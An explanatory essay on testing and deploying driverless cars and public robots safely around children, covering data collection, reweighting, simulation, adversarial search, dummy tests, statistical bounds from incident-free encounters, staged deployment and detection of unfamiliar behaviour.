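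Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap with accident records. In its early report on Cruise's encounters with pedestrians, NHTSA said the total number of relevant incidents was unknown. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* found that this was partly because the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by these cars. It describes a video of a Cruise car driving into a crosswalk while two women and two children were on it. Nobody was hit, so a count of collisions would leave the incident out.

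### Adding children to the data

**Targeted collection** means recording in places where there are many children. If 3% of the people in ordinary recordings are children, a company has to label about 33,000 people to get 1,000 children. Outside a school where 80% of the people are children, it has to label 1,250. Ma and colleagues got an improvement from extra images, which suggests that targeted collection would help detection, although their extra images weren't mainly of children.

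The difficulty with recording children is consent. Brandão notes that street recordings raise privacy problems and that some countries may specifically restrict photographing children. *Children and the Cars that Watch Them* (Bala, 2025) raises similar concerns about children who ride in self-driving cars, which collect revealing information about where the children go. The cars can also record children on the pavement, who haven't chosen to use them.

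A company could invite families to a closed street and, with the parents' permission and the children's agreement, record the children playing near parked cars. Nobody would be in danger, but children who know no traffic is coming may run more freely than they would on a street open to traffic.

To train a prediction model, the company could keep only each child's height and path and delete the images. Detectors are harder to train without images. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one detector that used only laser scans, which intrude least on privacy, found about 95% of pedestrians but scored 0.1 out of 100 at recognising children.

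**Reweighting** makes errors on children count more during training. In the earlier invented example of 980 adults and 20 children at a kerb, weighting each child 49 times as much as an adult would make the two groups count equally. A similar method shows the model rare examples more often or pastes them into other scenes. Ma and colleagues report that this helped with moderately rare classes, such as bicycles, but did not significantly improve results for classes with very few examples, such as strollers.

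Repeating the data from 20 children during training doesn't show the model how other children behave. If 8 of the 20 happened to run, the repetition makes the model more confident that 40% of children run, without any new evidence.

Reweighting can also distort the predictions. Suppose the model receives only positions and speeds, so it can't tell children from adults. If the two groups have equal weight, it predicts that everyone at a kerb has a 22.5% chance of stepping out, halfway between the 5% rate for adults and the 40% rate for children. That is four times the true rate on the ordinary street, but still too low outside the school, where the true rate is 33%. Reweighting works properly only if the model also receives information that distinguishes the groups, such as height.

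Developers can use simulators to create scenes that would be too dangerous to record with real children. For example, they can make a computer-generated child run out from behind a parked car, then repeat the scene with different clothes, weather and speeds. The simulator sets the child's position, so every image comes with an exact label. *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024) describes one synthetic dataset, VIPER, with about 254,000 labelled frames of city driving, including night, rain and snow.

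Simulation is probably more useful for detecting children than for predicting what they will do. A designer can scale a figure to a child's height and put it in any posture, but still has to decide when it runs. Sarker and colleagues point out that simulators depend on real recordings to model behaviour. If those recordings contain no child who breaks away from a parent, the designer has to guess how such a child would move, and a model trained on the simulation will learn that guess.

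Generated images may also look different enough from real ones to mislead a test. Li and colleagues avoided them for this reason.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Adding data gives the system more examples of rare behaviour, but it doesn't show where the system still fails. **Adversarial search** looks for those failures by running a simulated encounter, measuring how close the car came to hitting the child, and slightly changing the child's speed or starting time. The software keeps the changes that bring the car and child closer together.

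Suppose a simulation has four settings with ten possible values each, and 12 of the 10,000 combinations end in a collision. A developer who tries 100 combinations at random has an 11% chance of finding a collision. A search that starts from near misses will usually find one much sooner, if collisions occur at settings similar to those of near misses.

Researchers have also searched for failures in other parts of driving. Li and colleagues' DeepBillboard, for example, designs roadside billboards to cause steering errors. A search applied to children would need limits on what the simulated child can do, or it would mostly find children who sprint at 10 m/s or step out one metre in front of the car. Even with sensible limits, it would find failures without showing how often they happen. It also couldn't find behaviour that the simulator doesn't include. The mall robot in Osaka planned its escapes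 in a simulator based on only 19 cases of abuse, so a search there would have found only variations on what those children did.

**Tests with child dummies on closed tracks** cover the whole car, including its sensors and brakes. A motorised platform moves the dummy into the car's path, and engineers record when the car detects it, when it brakes and how fast it is going at impact. The Cruise test exposed a failure that would not have shown up in a detector's score.

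A dummy can also be too easy to avoid. In the standard child test of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, the dummy comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. It takes 0.72 seconds to cover one metre, while a child running at 3 m/s takes 0.33 seconds. Passing this test does not show that a car can stop for a child running at that speed. The dummy also follows a fixed path, so it never stops halfway or turns back.

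Waymo (2024) says that it checks its software with structured tests and simulation before deployment, and evaluates how it performs around vulnerable road users. It doesn't say there how the cars perform around children. Publishing the speeds at which the cars hit child dummies in tests would be an easy start, because it wouldn't affect any real child's privacy.

Children who are asked to confuse a robot can come up with behaviour that adult engineers don't think of. The designers record every trick that works. The robot needs to be slow, light and padded, and an adult has to be ready to stop it.

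Experiments with other aims provide some evidence for this. Children found the bumper switch on a robot called Robovie and walked close behind the robot, where its software ignored them.

A small group of children will mostly find common tricks. If one child in 20 would think of a particular trick, a session with 30 children has a 79% chance of revealing it. If only one child in 500 would think of it, the chance is 6%. Children in an organised session may also be more careful, or more inventive, than children who meet the robot in a corridor. Nobody can run such a session with a moving car.

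### How many clean encounters are enough?

Once a system has passed these tests, its designer needs to know how much a clean record proves. If the chance of failure in each encounter is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent encounters is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

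*p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If any failures occur, it needs more.

| Failures | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

In the escalation study, about 44 children an hour came to the robot's area. At that rate, a busy mall robot would collect 30,000 encounters in about 680 hours, or 85 eight-hour days. But those encounters wouldn't be independent, because children come in groups and the same ones come back. If children in groups of five all did much the same thing, the 30,000 encounters would count as only about 6,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1 in 2,000.

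The kind of encounter matters even more. If one child in 100 runs at the machine, 30,000 encounters include only 300 such runs. No failures in those 300 runs would show only that the machine fails less than 1% of the time when a child runs at it, which isn't very reassuring.

Driving enough miles to confirm an estimate of very rare collisions is impractical. To confirm Cruise's estimate of one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles, its cars would have had to drive 900 million miles without one, far more than they ever did. The estimate must have depended mostly on modelling, and therefore on scenarios that Cruise's documents described as incomplete.

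A software update also weakens the evidence gathered before it. Waymo's school bus violations began after a software change, so miles driven before that change could not have revealed the fault. Companies therefore have to rely partly on simulation and track tests, which they can repeat after every update.

### Starting small, with someone watching

Proving that a failure is rare takes so long that a company has to put a machine among children before it has the proof. **Staged deployment** limits the harm in the meantime. A robot might begin at 0.3 m/s in one corridor with an attendant beside it, and get more speed, more space and less supervision only after enough encounters without incident.

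After 1,000 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The next 1,000 encounters could then easily include three failures, so the company should raise the speed only to a level at which those three would be harmless.

Liang and colleagues advise researchers to test a public robot repeatedly, first in the laboratory and then on site, and to leave enough time to fix the problems that appear. They don't report how many failures this prevents.

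A human supervisor helps most when the machine is slow. If an attendant takes one second to press the stop button, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s travels 30 centimetres in that time, while a car at 17 mph travels 7.6 metres. People also stop paying attention when nothing happens for hours. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though a safety driver was at the wheel.

The attendant's presence can also make the test misleading. In South Korea and Osaka, robots had more trouble when no attendant or parent was near. A robot may pass its supervised stage with hardly any abuse, then run into trouble on its first day alone. An intermediate stage, with staff watching by camera from a nearby room, would make the test more realistic and keep help close.

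A robot tested only from 9 to 4 on weekdays may have thousands of encounters without incident before it meets a group of eight-year-olds without their parents. Before removing the robot's attendant, the company should count encounters with children separately and extend the trial to late afternoons, weekends and school holidays.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

A critic could object that no dataset, simulator or trial will cover everything children do. Liang and colleagues similarly say that no preparation covers every scenario a public robot might face.

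Training data can't include everything a child might do, but a planner doesn't need to recognise each behaviour. It can use the child's reachable set, meaning all the places she could get to within a given time, which is the same whether she is hopping or chasing a pigeon. Designers can also train the system to detect situations unlike its training data and slow down.

Software can detect unfamiliar behaviour in two common ways. It can compare what its sensors pick up with its training examples and raise an alarm if none are similar. Or it can compare its predictions with what people then do and raise an alarm when the errors grow. Fisac's drone used a version of the second method to lower the confidence it assigned to its model of a person.

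How well this would work for children is largely unknown. *Forecasting the Past* used left turns as unfamiliar cases, which are much less surprising than a child's dash. Ma and colleagues list recognising unfamiliar types of object as future work and call for realistic tests of it.

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the probability the models assigned to other pictures. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. A car that relied on such probabilities to detect unfamiliar scenes could treat a completely new scene as an ordinary one.

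The other weakness is that a monitor based on prediction errors, like Fisac's method, can't react to a girl at the kerb until she has started to run. It would help more with scenes that look strange beforehand, such as a street full of children in Halloween costumes or a game of tag between parked cars.

False alarms can far outnumber real ones without delaying the car much. Suppose a car passes 2,000 pedestrians a day and one of them does something dangerous and unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other people will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. If the car slows down gently for five seconds at each false alarm, it loses less than two minutes a day. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would lose about 17 minutes, which passengers would notice.

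Children who find that funny walks make a mall robot slow down will walk that way on purpose, a problem that cars mostly avoid. The designer can limit this by having the robot slow down without any other visible or audible reaction, but the children will still have found another way to obstruct it.

To measure how much warning such a monitor gives, researchers could leave one kind of behaviour, such as chasing a ball, out of the training data and then test the monitor on it. They should report how long the alarm sounded before the child reached the machine's path, and how many false alarms the monitor raised.
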